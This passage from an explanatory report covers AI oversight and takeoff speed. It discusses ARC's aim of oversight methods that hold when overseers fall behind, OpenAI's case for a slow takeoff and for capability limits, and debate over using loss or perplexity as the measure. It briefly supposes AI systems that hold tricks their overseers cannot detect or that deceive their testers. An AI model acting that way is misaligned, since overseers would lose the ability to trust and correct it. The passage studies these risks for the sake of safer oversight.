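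An obvious remedy, based on amplification, is for people to work with AI assistants until they understand enough to notice the picture in front of the camera. Christiano, Cotra and Xu accepted that this would help, but they could still describe a case in which it failed. Ordinary training might produce an AI that predicted the world in ways people couldn't understand even with that help. The most capable AI would then have information about some tricks that its overseers couldn't detect.

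Christiano had long hoped that amplification would keep the overseer ahead of the learner. At ARC he looked for a method that would still work if the overseer fell behind, and would therefore rely less on a small gap between their capabilities.

It would also rely less on gradual AI progress. A sudden breakthrough in one laboratory is a plausible story, so a method that fails after such a breakthrough doesn't pass ARC's test. Researchers who use the test can't assume that weaker systems will reveal every fault in time. Christiano had made that assumption in his 2018 reply to Yudkowsky, when he said researchers could run many experiments on smaller systems first.

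ARC's approach grew out of Christiano's 2017 demand for secure methods, which work even under the worst conditions, and applied that demand to the hardest part of oversight. Christiano still assumed that powerful AI would come from machine learning, so continuity of method remained important to him.

Researchers also need time to find such a method, and they may not have enough if a fast takeoff starts soon. A developer could use the method at any pace of takeoff, but may have to fall back on testing each system and fixing what goes wrong if researchers don't find it.

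In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session, Christiano left open whether such an ad hoc approach was realistic. He thought the answer depended on how much people could verify and how "alien" the knowledge inside AI systems would be. He noticed that more experimentally minded researchers tended to be more optimistic about this. If they are right, ARC's standard may reject methods that would have worked. Otherwise, those methods could pass years of tests and then fail in the same way as the vault's camera.

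### Making progress gradual on purpose

So far in this report, gradual takeoff has been a forecast, but by 2023 OpenAI was also treating it as a goal. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that the safest combination was for powerful AI to arrive soon but take off slowly. He thought an early arrival would make it easier for developers to coordinate, and a slow takeoff would give people time to work out safety through experience.

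Altman also wanted to avoid a large overhang of unused computing power. Suppose the computing power available for AI doubles every year. If someone finds a crucial algorithm next year, they can run it on twice today's computing power. If they find it in five years, they will have 32 times as much, so the algorithm may have a far more sudden effect.

Two writers outside OpenAI tried to set out the strongest case for this view. They thought a month during takeoff was worth more than a month before it, because researchers could study very powerful systems and governments would have something concrete to regulate. They also expected developers to use each generation of AI to help align the next, for example GPT-5 to align GPT-6. They wrote that continuous progress is better for this than a sudden jump, even if takeoff is fairly fast.

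One reader objected that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. Companies can develop AI sooner, but that doesn't guarantee the later stages will take longer.

Another reader used made-up survival odds to defend the gamble:

| Kind of world | Chance of survival if companies speed up | Chance of survival if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| The technology allows a fast takeoff and alignment is hard | 0% | 1% |
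| Overhangs matter a great deal and alignment is only tricky | 50% | 5% |

If both worlds are equally likely, the chance of survival is 25% with speeding up and 3% without it. Nearly all of the difference comes from assuming that faster development raises the odds tenfold in the second world. A reader who thinks that extra years of preparation matter more than avoiding an overhang would reverse those figures and reach the opposite conclusion.

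Later in 2023, OpenAI leaders Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested a more direct way to slow takeoff, writing that developers could agree to limit how much the most advanced AI improves each year.

On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argued for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI companies to agree on the limits and to have adequate safeguards before each increase in capability.

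This resembles ALBA's throttle, which lets a designer raise a learner's capability only as far as its overseer can handle. The resemblance doesn't show that Altman and Brockman got the idea from Christiano. Unlike the throttle, which a designer can use alone, these limits are meant to bind competing companies.

Setting a limit requires a measure of capability, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested basing common limits partly on how well a model predicts text. A company would not cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring its AI's behaviour. Researchers train a model to reduce its loss, L, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. They often report this as perplexity, e^L. A perplexity of 8 means the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing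 among eight equally likely options.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published the corresponding figures for Anthropic, the AI company he co-founded. But he pointed out that this loss measures only the first stage of training. Companies then use reinforcement learning to teach a model to write code and solve scientific problems, which can make it much more capable without lowering its measured loss. He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting a model's strength after that first stage, but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

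Limiting only one source of an AI's capabilities won't keep them at a safe level. If companies want to use capability limits to ensure that overseers can still supervise each AI, they will have to measure what it can do after all its training, including whether it can deceive the people who test it.

Even a good measure would limit how far companies go before the next check but not how fast they get there. A company with excellent safeguards could pass several limits in a month. Each step might be small enough for its overseers to handle while the overall change was still sudden for everyone else. If the limits are far apart, a company could obey all of them and still train a system that its previous system can't supervise.
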